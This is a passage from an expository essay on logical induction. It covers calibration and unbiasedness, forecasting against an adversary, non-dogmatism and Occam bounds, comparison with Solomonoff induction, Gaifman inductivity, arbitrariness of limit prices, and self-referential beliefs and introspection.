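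A reader of *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* objected that the 2016 algorithm is not quite a market in this sense, because it has a firm that trades with the market maker but no other trader to balance the firm's orders. The market maker in effect fills that role. It takes the opposite side of every trade the firm makes, and it always loses less than $1. Wentworth's additional trader can copy it.

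The additional trader can behave very differently in other markets. It doesn't have to be efficient, and it can impose any prices for a million days if its budget covers the losses. A logical inductor also doesn't have to simulate traders to calculate its prices. Wentworth showed only that some market would produce the same prices, so a faster method might still exist.

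## Calibration and the learning of frequencies

A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, about 20% of the days when she gives 20%, and so on. It takes a long record to show that her 70% forecasts are wrong, because a single dry day is consistent with a 70% chance of rain. The same test works in mathematics, even though nothing there is left to chance. Whether a particular digit of pi is a 7 is already settled before anyone computes it, but if a reasoner gives a 10% probability to each of a thousand such claims before computing the digits, about a hundred should turn out to be true.

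Garrabrant and colleagues test a logical inductor on a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, each of which the axioms must prove or refute. They compare the probability the inductor assigns to φ_n on day n with the truth of φ_n. A program must be able to write out φ_n in time polynomial in n, but finding the proof may take far longer, so the inductor usually has to assign the probability without one.

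### Calibration and bias

The first result, *recurring calibration*, concerns the proportion of true sentences among those whose price on their day was in a chosen range, such as 79 to 81 cents. Days with prices near the edge of the range count only in part, because traders' orders have to be continuous. If the counts add up to infinity and the proportion converges, its limit is between 79% and 81%. If the counts add up to infinity but the proportion doesn't converge, it still has a *limit point* in that range, a value it keeps coming arbitrarily close to forever.

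Calibration alone is easy to fake. Suppose a reasoner prices 100 claims at 80 cents each, and only 70 are true. If she also prices 50 obvious theorems at 80 cents, 120 of the 150 claims are true, exactly 80%. But anyone who can recognize the obvious theorems can see that 80 cents is too low a price for them.

*Recurring unbiasedness* deals with this trick. Give each day i a weight w_i between 0 and 1. An efficient program must be able to write out the weights as continuous formulas in the prices so far, as it does for a trader's orders, and they must add up to infinity. Let v_i be 1 if φ_i is true and 0 if it is false. The bias up to day n is

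[w₁(P₁(φ₁) − v₁) + … + w_n(P_n(φ_n) − v_n)] ÷ (w₁ + … + w_n).

For every such choice of weights, 0 is a limit point of the bias, so if the bias converges, it converges to 0. Weights that select the obvious theorems would reveal the faker's bias. Recurring calibration follows from selecting the sentences priced between 79 and 81 cents.

### Clusters of related sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which a sensible reasoner can't do better than a guarantee of a limit point. It uses the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) has too many digits for anyone to write down. The first sentence in the sequence states that the Ack(1, 1)th digit of pi is even. The next 10 all state that the Ack(2, 2)th digit is even, the next 100 that the Ack(3, 3)th digit is even, and so on. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should price each sentence at 50 cents.

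Suppose the digits turn out as follows:

| Cluster | Sentences | Digit | True sentences so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | even | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | odd | 9% |
| 3 | 100 | even | 91% |
| 4 | 1,000 | even | 99% |
| 5 | 10,000 | odd | 10% |
| 6 | 100,000 | even | 91% |

By its end, each cluster contains about nine tenths of all the sentences so far, so the latest digit largely determines the overall proportion of true sentences. The sixth cluster lasts 100,000 days, and that proportion is between 40% and 60% on only about 8,300 of them. The reasoner therefore looks badly calibrated on most days, even though she assigns every sentence the correct probability.

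Garrabrant and colleagues want to know whether the price of φ_n itself is reasonable, so they reject the alternative of testing her conditional probabilities. One might consider that test because the sentences in a cluster are all true or all false together. But recovering the price of φ_n from conditional probabilities would require combining 2^(n−1) cases, and the small errors in so many cases could make the answer useless.

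No trader can exploit the reasoner's swings in calibration without predicting the digits. The tenth cluster has a billion sentences, so a trader that buys a share of each at 50 cents spends $500 million before it learns the digit, and loses it all if the digit is odd. If it limits its possible losses by buying one share per cluster, its bets are much like bets on a series of fair coin tosses at a fair price.

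The limit point still rules out a proportion of true sentences that stays above 60% forever. For that to happen, every digit from some cluster onwards would have to be even, since one odd digit brings the proportion down to 10% or less. A trader could then buy one share per cluster, waiting for each digit before buying again, and make 50 cents on each, so its profit would grow without limit.

### What timely feedback adds

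The bias must converge to 0 if the reasoner learns how each chosen sentence turned out before pricing the next. This result is called *unbiasedness from feedback*. It requires an increasing sequence of days f(1), f(2), f(3), … with these properties:

- Every f(n) is greater than n, and a program can compute it in time polynomial in f(n).
- The weights are zero on all other days.
- A program can determine whether the sentence for day f(n) is true in time at most proportional to f(n+1).

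In the cluster example, one could choose a sentence, wait until somebody could have computed its digit, and then choose another from the cluster reached by then, but the waits would be enormous.

A calculation in Vovk, Takemura and Shafer's *Defensive Forecasting* shows why feedback matters. Suppose a trader starts with $1 and suspects that the prices are too high. For each dollar it has, it sells 0.05 of a share of the next chosen sentence, so each result multiplies its money by

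1 + 0.05 × (price − v),

where v is again 1 or 0. The trader can never lose more than its first dollar. If the prices of n chosen sentences are 10 cents too high on average, its money has grown by a factor of at least e^(0.0025n), which is about 12 for a thousand sentences. If the prices were this far off for ever larger n, the trader would exploit the market. But it has to know how much money it has before each bet, so this strategy works only if the last bet has been settled.

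### Learning when the answers come ever later

The idea of waiting for feedback comes from *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), a paper on a simpler problem. As in the online learning described earlier, a program consults a list of forecasters, but the delay between a prediction and its result keeps growing. In the paper's example, the forecasters predict a series of real coin tosses. They predict the first toss once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times, and so on, and they see each result only after making all their predictions about it.

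The best forecast is always 50%, which incurs a penalty of ¼ per prediction under squared error. A gambler who always forecasts heads with certainty incurs a penalty of 0 or 1. She does worse on average, but whenever a new coin lands heads, her total penalty so far is at most a tenth of the maximum, while the total from always forecasting 50% is a quarter of the maximum. If the list also includes a gambler who always forecasts tails, no method can keep its average regret (how far its average score falls short of the best forecaster's) close to zero. There will be infinitely many coins after which the method is behind one gambler or the other by at least 15% of the maximum penalty.

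Giving later predictions less weight would solve the problem for these coins, but not if the kth coin came up for prediction 10^(10^k) times. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor's algorithm, EvOp, instead compares forecasters two at a time. For each pair, it selects predictions on which the two clearly disagree, choosing each one only after learning the result of the last. It adds up the differences between their penalties, with a small allowance in favour of the forecaster it is judging. Each forecaster's score is its worst result against any rival, adjusted for positions on the list, and EvOp copies the forecaster with the best score. The gamblers are now tested only once per coin, and they gradually fall behind.

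If some forecaster on the list gives the true probabilities for part of the sequence, EvOp's predictions for that part converge to them. But EvOp may do badly if every forecaster is slightly wrong, and the proven bounds on how fast it converges are extremely weak. It also isn't designed to make the probabilities of related claims consistent with each other. The proof assumes that outcomes are truly random. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor expected the method to work for digits of pi too, but they had no satisfactory definition of what it means for a fixed sequence to look random to anyone with limited computing time.

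### Why a hard digit of pi costs 10 cents

*Logical Induction*, published later that year, defines apparent randomness relative to the reasoner's own prices. A sequence of sentences is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if the weighted proportion of true sentences converges to p for every choice of weights allowed in recurring unbiasedness. This means that no efficient method of selecting sentences, even one that uses the prices, finds a group that is true more or less often than the rest.

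Let φ_n be the claim that digit number Ack(n, n) of pi is a 7, and suppose this sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 10%. Then the price of φ_n on day n can exceed 12 cents only finitely many times. Suppose instead that it did so infinitely often, and give φ_n a weight of 0 when this price is 11 cents or less, 1 when it is 12 cents or more, and something in between otherwise. The weights add up to infinity, so by the definition of pseudorandomness the weighted proportion of true sentences converges to 10%. But the weighted average price is always above 11 cents, so the bias stays above half a cent from some day on, which contradicts recurring unbiasedness.

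The same argument works for any price above 10 cents, and the reverse argument works for any price below, so the price of φ_n on day n must approach 10 cents. The price of each particular sentence eventually goes to $1 or $0, once the reasoner can compute the digit.

The 10% price depends on the unproven assumption that the digits of pi are pseudorandom in this sense. If an efficient program could predict some of the digits, traders would use it, and the prices would have to reflect its predictions.

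The cluster sentences aren't pseudorandom by this definition, because the proportion of true ones doesn't converge. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore give a second version that uses only *patient* weights. Weights are patient if, for some function f like the one above, the total weight between day n and day f(n) doesn't exceed a fixed limit, whatever n is. If the digit can be computed by day f(n), a huge cluster can't count as a huge number of separate successes under these weights. If the cluster sentences are true half the time under all patient weights, their prices approach 50 cents. The second version also allows the right probability to vary from sentence to sentence.

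### Forecasting against an opponent

Statisticians had asked a similar question about ordinary events. Philip Dawid discussed calibration as a standard for forecasters in 1982, which raised the question of whether a forecaster could meet it whatever the weather did. David Oakes proved in 1985 that no deterministic method can. In Dawid's example from the same year, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so the forecast is too low on every rainy day and too high on every dry day. The same problem arises with the sentence that is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents, which made discontinuous traders so dangerous.

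Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can avoid this problem by randomizing. She draws each forecast from a distribution she chooses, and the weather can't depend on the result of the draw. She can then keep her expected calibration error as small as she likes in the long run, whatever the weather.

Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, gave a particularly simple method. The forecaster uses only round numbers, such as 0%, 10% and 20%, and for each one she records the number of rainy days minus the number the forecast implied. If this difference is exactly zero for some forecast, she uses that forecast. Otherwise, she finds two neighbouring forecasts, the lower with too many rainy days and the higher with too few. If there have been 6 too many at 40% and 2 too few at 50%, she forecasts 40% with probability ¼ and 50% with probability ¾, because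 ¼ × 6 = ¾ × 2. Whether or not it rains, her new error will then, on average, roughly cancel against the old ones.

Foster and Hart describe this method as "backcasting" more than forecasting, since it corrects past errors without predicting anything. Calibration is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, because a forecaster can achieve it without ever looking at the sky.

Randomness becomes unnecessary if the test of calibration is continuous. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (2008, first presented in 2004), Kakade and Foster count each forecast partly towards both of the nearest round numbers. A forecast of 47.5% counts ¼ towards 40% and ¾ towards 50%. With the same records as before, 6 too many at 40% and 2 too few at 50%, the weighted past errors cancel at 47.5%, so the forecaster can announce that number without choosing at random. Anyone who wants calibration in the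 ordinary sense can round the announced number at random, to 40% a quarter of the time and to 50% otherwise.

For more than two possible outcomes, Kakade and Foster define a continuous rule that shifts any proposed forecast by the past errors of nearby forecasts. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some forecast unchanged, and their algorithm outputs that forecast.

Vovk and colleagues reached a similar result in 2005 using a betting game. Before each forecast, a gambler called Skeptic announces how many shares he will buy at every possible price, and his order must vary continuously with the price. The forecaster then chooses a price at which Skeptic trades nothing, or $1 or $0 if there is no such price, so Skeptic can never make money. The market maker in logical induction sets the price of a single sentence in the same way. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends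 the method to many related quantities, which require a fixed-point argument, as they do in logical induction.

Vovk and colleagues turn any continuous betting strategy into a forecasting method in this way. To test calibration, Skeptic bets on the event if past forecasts near the current one were too low and against it if they were too high. When they tried this on 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones, the forecasts fell towards zero and then rose, levelling off for a while around 50%. In Dawid's example, the forecasts approach 50%, some from slightly below and some from slightly above. Whether it rains still depends on which side of 50% the forecast falls, but no continuous test can separate the two groups sharply enough to find a fault.

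### What is new for mathematics

Skeptic learns the outcome after every forecast, so he always knows how much money he has. Logical induction instead has to value a trader's holdings in every plausible world, because a mathematical claim may be settled very late or never.

The traders can also use knowledge that calibration doesn't measure. A forecaster who gave every digit of pi a 10% chance of being a 7, including digits she computed yesterday, could be perfectly calibrated. Vovk and colleagues can prevent this by letting Skeptic's bets depend on information that both players see before the forecast. In logical induction, the traders include every efficient program that could compute such information itself. A single set of prices, covering sentences that imply or contradict one another, must keep all of them from exploiting the market.

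Kakade and Foster can state how fast the errors of their forecasting methods shrink, whereas the theorems about logical inductors give no bound on how long the bias can take to become small.

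## Questions that no proof settles

A logical inductor's price for any sentence converges, because a trader could otherwise profit without limit from its swings. The limit price is $1 for a theorem and $0 for a sentence that the axioms refute, and the limit prices of all sentences together are coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the limit price of an undecidable sentence is strictly between $0 and $1, a property they call *non-dogmatism*.

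### A dollar spent in halves

The proof uses a trader that buys one share of a sentence φ each time φ's price halves. If the trader starts with $1, it spends half of its remaining money on each purchase.

| Price falls to | Money left | Shares held | Net worth if φ is true | Net worth if φ is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 50 cents | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
| 25 cents | 25 cents | 2 | $1.25 | −$0.75 |
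| 12.5 cents | 12.5 cents | 3 | $2.13 | −$0.88 |
| 6.25 cents | 6.25 cents | 4 | $3.06 | −$0.94 |

If the axioms don't refute φ, a world where φ is true stays plausible forever, so a trader that buys shares of φ at low prices would exploit the market if the price approached zero. The limit price must therefore be above zero. A similar trader that sells shares as the price approaches $1 shows that the limit price is below $1 unless the axioms prove φ.

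Statisticians have a related principle called Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". They avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 for anything except logical truths and falsehoods, because Bayes' theorem can never move a probability away from 0 or 1. A logical inductor can break this rule on any given day, for example by assigning probability 1 to the false claim that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four. But its prices can move away from 0 and 1, so it eventually recovers.

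Non-dogmatism about single sentences doesn't guarantee sensible beliefs about whole theories. ZFC, the standard theory of sets, has infinitely many axioms. Suppose an inductor starts with no assumptions about sets and, in the limit, treats each axiom as an independent coin toss. It would assign probability 1/1,024 to the first ten axioms all being true, and probability zero to the whole theory.

Garrabrant and colleagues ruled this out with a theorem they call *uniform non-dogmatism*. Suppose a program can list the sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … and all of them together are consistent with the axioms. Then their limit prices are all at least ε (epsilon), a single number above zero. If φ_n is the claim that the first n axioms of ZFC are all true, the limit prices fall as n grows but never go below ε. ZFC as a whole therefore has positive probability, provided it is consistent.

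To see why, imagine a trader that buys one share of any listed sentence at 50 cents or less, then one at 25 cents or less, and so on. If the limit prices came arbitrarily close to zero, the trader could always make its next purchase. It would spend at most $1 in total, and each share would be worth $1 in a world where every sentence on the list is true.

The floor ε depends on the list. For individual sentences, the *Occam bounds* relate the floor to simplicity. Let κ(φ) be, roughly, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. For every sentence φ that the axioms don't refute,

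P_∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)),

where P_∞(φ) is the limit price of φ, and C is a positive number that depends on the inductor but not on φ. Each extra bit halves the guaranteed minimum. There is a matching upper limit, 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)), for every sentence that the axioms don't prove. One trader can enforce the lower bound by running every program in turn and setting aside money to bet on whatever it prints, with half as much for each extra bit of length.

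### Predicting the weather with limit prices

The Occam bounds resemble a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Suppose a computer runs a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses, and let M(σ) be the probability that its output begins with the string of bits σ. If a program of k bits prints some sequence, every initial part of that sequence has a probability of at least 2^(−k). M is called the *universal semimeasure*, with "semi" because some programs stop printing, so the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1, given the output so far, may add up to less than 1. M predicts nearly as well as any computable method, but no program can compute it.

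A logical inductor can also predict data. Add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to its language, where b_i might stand for "it rains on day i", and give it no axioms about them. Let P_∞(σ) be the limit price of the claim that the data begin with σ. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that some positive C satisfies

P_∞(σ) ≥ C × M(σ)

for every σ. This relation is called *domination*. It means that the total log loss of the limit prices exceeds that of Solomonoff's predictor by at most ln(1/C), however long the data are. If C were one in a thousand, the extra loss would be at most 6.9, whether there were ten bits or a million. The market of Kelly bettors had a bound of the same form, with the best bettor's initial share of the money in place of C.

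The domination is strict because M doesn't dominate the limit prices in return. To see this, let b_i mark the ith sentence of arithmetic as true or false. Suppose the bits must respect "and", "or" and "not" and mark every theorem of Peano arithmetic as true. A program can list these requirements, so by uniform non-dogmatism the limit prices give all of them together a positive probability. If M did too, a computer running random coin tosses as its program would have some chance of printing a complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic. Logicians have proved that this chance is zero.

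This also explains why Solomonoff's predictor can't handle uncertainty about logic by conditioning on more axioms each day. The probability that all the axioms so far are true shrinks to zero, so its conditional probabilities may be unreliable.

The guarantee applies to the limit prices, which no program can compute. The inductor's daily prices approach them, but on any given day its forecast of tomorrow's rain may be far off.

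### Conditional prices

Forecasting rain from past weather requires conditional probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional price of φ given ψ in the usual way, as the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, but they cap it at 1 because the inductor may not yet have learned how "and" relates these sentences. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents on day 17 and ψ costs 1 cent, the uncapped conditional probability is 1,200%. A trader could then buy ψ, sell "φ and ψ", and make at least 11 cents, guaranteed. A logical inductor can offer such profits on day 17, but not forever.

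If one conditions a logical inductor on ψ every day, the resulting prices are a logical inductor for the original axioms plus ψ, so they have the same long-run guarantees. This property, called *closure under conditioning*, also holds when the condition grows by one sentence each day, as long as an efficient program can write out the sentences. One can therefore turn an inductor with no axioms into one for Peano arithmetic.

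A pair of trades shows why this works. Suppose ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 30, so the conditional price of φ is 60 cents. A trader buys a share of "φ and ψ" for 30 cents and sells six-tenths of a share of ψ for the same amount. If ψ is false, the trader breaks even. If ψ is true, it gains 40 cents when φ is true and loses 60 when φ is false, just as if it had bought φ for 60 cents. So a trader that could exploit the conditional prices could exploit the original ones with pairs of trades like this.

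Scott Garrabrant proposed a tidier variant in *Universal inductors*. A universal inductor assigns probabilities to strings of bits that are coherent every day, so no conditional probability exceeds 1. *What are universal inductors again* explains how to let the bits stand for sentences of any theory and condition on those that correspond to proven theorems. The same universal inductor then works for Peano arithmetic, ZFC or a stronger theory.

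### Certainty from examples

Someone who checks a claim for every number up to a trillion and finds no exception usually becomes more confident that it holds for all numbers. In 1964, Haim Gaifman proposed that their probability for the general claim should approach 1 as they check more and more numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property *Gaifman inductivity*, and logical inductors don't have it.

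A logical inductor never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, however many numbers it checks for an encoded contradiction. The axioms can't exclude worlds with extra, "nonstandard" numbers larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). In some of those worlds, a nonstandard number counts as encoding a proof of a contradiction.

One might still want to require Gaifman inductivity, but a reasoner who had it would know a great deal. Her limit price for Goldbach's conjecture would be $1 if the conjecture is true, because every case is provable, and $0 if it is false, because a counterexample would refute it. A program could achieve this much by pricing any such claim at $1 until it found a counterexample.

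Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable process can have limit probabilities that are Gaifman inductive, non-dogmatic and even weakly coherent. The conflict arises with sentences like the twin prime conjecture, which has the form "for every n, there is a pair of twin primes above n".

- Suppose the conjecture is false. Then for some n, no pair lies above n. This is a true claim about all numbers, and a program can check each case, so Gaifman inductivity gives it a limit price of $1. The conjecture contradicts it and must have a limit price of $0.
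- Suppose the conjecture is true. Then the axioms can't refute it, so non-dogmatism gives it a limit price above $0.

The limit price is therefore positive exactly when the conjecture is true. The same holds for every claim of the form "for every n there is some m such that …", where a program can check the condition for any given n and m. A limit price is positive exactly when there is a day and a fraction of a cent such that the price stays above that fraction on every later day. A program could therefore translate every "for every … there is …" claim into an equivalent "there is … such that for every …" claim, which logicians have long known to be impossible.

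Dropping the non-dogmatism requirement does not remove the conflict if the limit probabilities must be fully coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues kept computability and coherence in the limit and gave up Gaifman inductivity. This seems the right choice for a theory of limited reasoners, though such reasoners then lack a kind of confidence that working mathematicians have.

### Two earlier priors

Two priors over sentences from just before Sawin and Demski's theorem fall on opposite sides of this choice. Demski's 2012 prior uses the same kind of imaginary source as Eisenstat's later one, but Demski's source discards every sentence that contradicts its earlier announcements, while Eisenstat's discards only those that do so by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone. A program can approximate Demski's prior by keeping each sentence until it finds a contradiction and then correcting itself. The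 prior is also coherent and non-dogmatic, so it can't be Gaifman inductive.

Drawing sentences one at a time is a poor way to reach a theory with infinitely many axioms. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes a modified version that draws programs instead, each of which can print an endless list of sentences. A single draw can then produce all the axioms of some infinite theories, so those theories get positive probability.

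Marcus Hutter and colleagues took the opposite position in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012). They assigned probabilities to worlds and derived each sentence's probability from the worlds where it is true. One can build such a prior by choosing, for each sentence that could be true, a world where it is true and every object has a name, then giving the chosen worlds positive weights that add up to 1. "Everything has the property" is then exactly as probable as all its named cases being true together, so the prior is Gaifman inductive. It is also non-dogmatic, but by Sawin and Demski's theorem, no program can even approximate it in the limit.

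### Putnam's argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam criticised Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build an *inductive logic*, a formal system for working out how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam argued that for any computable method of prediction, there is a simple pattern that it never learns from data.

For any program that gives a probability for the next bit in a sequence, another program can run that forecaster and print 0 if the forecaster gives 1 a probability of at least 50%, and 1 otherwise. The resulting sequence follows a computable rule, but the forecaster never gives the correct bit a probability above 50%. Its log loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, on every bit, while a forecaster that uses the rule has zero loss. So no computable forecaster can dominate all the others. Dawid's weather example, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, uses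 the same construction.

Putnam's argument applies to a logical inductor's daily prices, because a program can compute them and output the opposite of what they predict. It doesn't apply to the limit prices or to Solomonoff's predictor, because neither is computable.

Putnam also wanted an inductive logic whose language is rich enough for science and whose probabilities are in some sense accessible. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, measured how far these two aims conflict once the language includes arithmetic. They began with a framework that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, which applies Gaifman's condition to all general claims, however complicated. Every true sentence of arithmetic must then have probability 1, and every false one probability 0. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, so no such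 formula can define these probabilities either, which puts them far beyond anything a program could approach.

Mercier and colleagues then dropped Gaifman's condition and required only that theorems have probability 1 and that the probability of at least one of two incompatible sentences being true be the sum of their probabilities. Some priors of this kind are *limit-computable*, meaning a program can output guesses that converge to each probability. One can be built by going through all the sentences in order and adding each to Peano arithmetic, or adding its negation if the theory so far refutes it. This prior gives every sentence probability 0 or 1, so conditioning can't change any probability, but averaging several such priors with different assumptions about the data allows some learning.

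They also proved that no program can approach such probabilities only from below, or only from above, so its guesses don't even guarantee a minimum. Mercier and colleagues concluded that limit-computable probabilities are useless in practice, because for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile". Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually know something about how fast their errors shrink.

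This criticism applies fully to the limit prices of a logical inductor, which are limit-computable in this sense. But Mercier and colleagues also called for a middle ground, a computable way of assigning probabilities that learns logic as it goes. Logical induction, which they don't discuss, arguably fits that description, because its daily prices are computable and the criterion constrains how they change as they approach the limit.

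### How arbitrary are the limit prices?

The limit price of an undecidable sentence depends on the inductor, and one can choose that price almost freely. For example, to make the limit price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" 1 cent, one can run the standard algorithm with an additional trader that the budgeter doesn't limit. When the price is p dollars, this trader orders 0.01 − p shares, so it buys below 1 cent and sells above.

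The market maker keeps the total gain of all the traders below $1, and the others' total loss can't exceed $2, so the additional trader always gains less than $3. If each share were worth exactly 1 cent, none of its trades would lose money. So its loss if the sentence is true can't exceed 99 times its gain if the sentence is false, and must be less than $297. Because its losses are limited, the proof that no efficient trader can exploit the prices still works. But if the price settled at 2 cents, the additional trader would sell about a hundredth of a share every day, and its gains would grow without limit in plausible worlds where the sentence is false. The limit price must therefore be 1 cent.

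The same method can match any coherent probabilities for finitely many sentences as closely as one likes, so the possible limits are *dense* in this sense. It doesn't work for infinitely many sentences at once. A coherent reasoner could be certain of one complete description of a world so complicated that no program can approach it in the limit, and every logical inductor's limit gives that world probability zero. There are also only countably many limits, since there are only countably many programs. A comment on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* points out that most weighted averages of two different limits therefore aren't limits of any logical inductor.

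Two inductors might still roughly agree about data. *Universal inductors* asks whether the limits of any two universal inductors must dominate each other. If they do, neither limit's total log loss can ever exceed the other's by more than a fixed amount.

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, shows that an efficient trader could exploit even a reasoner who knew the limit prices and posted them every day from the start. There are 2^m possible strings for the first m bits of the data, and their prices add up to $1, so at least one costs no more than 2^(−m) dollars. The trader goes through all strings of every length in turn, buying $1 worth of one each day and selling it the next. Since prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, so it never risks more than $1. But on some days its dollar buys over a thousand shares, on others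 over a million, and each of those shares is worth $1 in some plausible world, so its possible gains have no upper limit.

The argument is sound for bits that the axioms leave open. Diffractor also gave a version for arithmetic that used a series of consistency claims. A commenter pointed out that some of these claims imply others, so not every combination is possible. The commenter suggested using self-referential sentences instead. Real logical inductors avoid the problem because their prices keep moving, and the trader can't count on getting its dollar back.

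Diffractor concluded that the criterion may be too strict and suggested two ways to relax it. One would ignore gains in sets of worlds with probability zero. The other would require the trader's net worth to grow steadily towards infinity, since this trader is usually $1 down and only occasionally far ahead. The same commenter sketched a trader that would exploit fixed prices even under the second proposal. It buys and holds shares in longer and longer combinations of claims, chosen so that the price keeps falling.

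The result shows that a trader can exploit a reasoner by the criterion's standard without gaining anything in the worlds the reasoner considers possible. It doesn't undermine any guarantee about the prices that a logical inductor actually posts, and the inductor's limit prices couldn't satisfy the definition anyway, because a market has to be computable. The proof of non-dogmatism depends on counting gains in plausible worlds regardless of their probability, so any weaker criterion would need another way to keep the prices of undecidable sentences above zero.

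The freedom to choose limit prices seems a more serious objection, at least to the idea that the criterion captures everything about good mathematical reasoning. Bayesian priors are arbitrary too, but evidence often makes people with different priors agree. Almost all mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, yet a logical inductor can satisfy the criterion while pricing that claim near 1 cent forever. Someone who believes the claim can condition on it and get a logical inductor for the stronger theory, but by Gödel's theorem that theory can't prove its own consistency either.

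## Beliefs about one's own present and future beliefs

A program computes a logical inductor's prices, so Peano arithmetic can describe them, and the market has to price sentences about its own prices. Some of these sentences refer to themselves. By Gödel's *diagonal lemma*, for any property arithmetic can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. So for each day n there is a sentence χ_n (chi) that is provably equivalent to "the price of χ_n on day n is below 50 cents".

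The sentence χ_n is true exactly when its price on day n is below 50 cents, so no price for it is accurate. A trader who bought χ_n below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above could profit whatever the price, so the logical induction criterion allows only orders that change continuously with the price.

### Too close to call

A permitted trader might buy one share at 49 cents or less, nothing at 50 cents or more, and a fraction of a share in between. At 49.9 cents it buys a tenth of a share and gains about 5 cents. If the price were that low infinitely often, the trader could wait for each result before buying again, and its profit would grow without limit. Another trader can profit in the same way by selling above 50 cents. Other traders can respond to prices within a thousandth of a cent of 50 cents, so the price must converge to 50 cents.

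The sentence χ_n says that its own price on day n is below 50 cents, and that price can't approach 50 cents from one side only. If it were always just below 50 cents, every χ_n would be true, and a trader could nearly double its money each time by buying at anything under 51 cents. The price therefore keeps falling on both sides of 50 cents, and no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it will be on. In the 2016 algorithm, the market maker posts the first acceptable fraction its search finds, and the traders don't have time to run that search.

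Garrabrant and colleagues call the general result *paradox resistance*. If p is a fraction strictly between 0 and 1, and the axioms prove for every n that χ_n is equivalent to "P_n(χ_n) < p", then P_n(χ_n) converges to p. Suppose p is 80% and a share in χ_n pays $1 if χ_n is true. A trader who buys at just under 80 cents gains about 20 cents, and one who buys at just over 80 cents loses about 80. Buying therefore breaks even if the price is just under 80 cents on four days out of five. By recurring unbiasedness, the proportion of true sentences returns arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often.

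*Logical Induction* illustrates self-referential beliefs with a person whose friend owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks her how likely it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, she will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If she becomes confident that she will, her probability is too high for the claim to be true. If she becomes confident that she won't, her probability is low and the claim is true. She ends up so close to 80% that she can't tell whether the scanner will show a probability below it.

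### Knowing today's prices

Most sentences about prices aren't paradoxical. Let ψ_n be "the price of φ_n on day n is above 70 cents". A sensible market should give ψ_n a high price if φ_n costs 75 cents that day and a low price if it costs 60 cents.

Logical inductors can learn about their own beliefs because they learn to recognize theorems before seeing the proofs. If an efficient program can write out an endless sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if its proof appears long after day n. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy underpriced theorems and profit once they were proved. This result is called *provability induction*. In the 2017 version of their paper, Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate it with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the ones he can't yet check.

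The same argument works for orders that depend continuously on prices. A trader can buy one share of ψ_n when φ_n costs 71 cents or more, none when it costs 70 cents or less, and a fraction of a share at prices in between. Whenever the trader buys, ψ_n is provably true, so the trader would exploit the market if ψ_n stayed cheap on those days. The trader doesn't need to predict the price of φ_n, because its order is a formula in the prices and the market maker sets both prices together.

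The *introspection* theorem covers any efficiently computable sequence φ_n, any lower and upper bounds a_n and b_n that an efficient program can write out as continuous formulas in the prices, and any efficiently computable positive margins δ_n that shrink to zero. There are then errors ε_n, also shrinking to zero, such that:

- if a_n + δ_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n − δ_n, the price of "a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n" on day n is above 1 − ε_n;
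- if P_n(φ_n) ≤ a_n − δ_n or P_n(φ_n) ≥ b_n + δ_n, that price is below ε_n.

The theorem doesn't restrict the price of the claim when P_n(φ_n) is within the margin of a bound. This gap is necessary because χ_n claims that its own price is below 50 cents. Without the gap, the market would have to price χ_n near $1 whenever its price was below 50 cents, which is a contradiction.

### A truth predicate made of probabilities

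An earlier result from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses a similar gap. Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth is based on the liar paradox. If a language had a formula True such that True("φ") was equivalent to φ for every sentence φ, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence equivalent to the statement that it is not true.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a "loophole" found by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They replaced the truth predicate with a symbol P for probability and proved that some coherent assignment of probabilities satisfies, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

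if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

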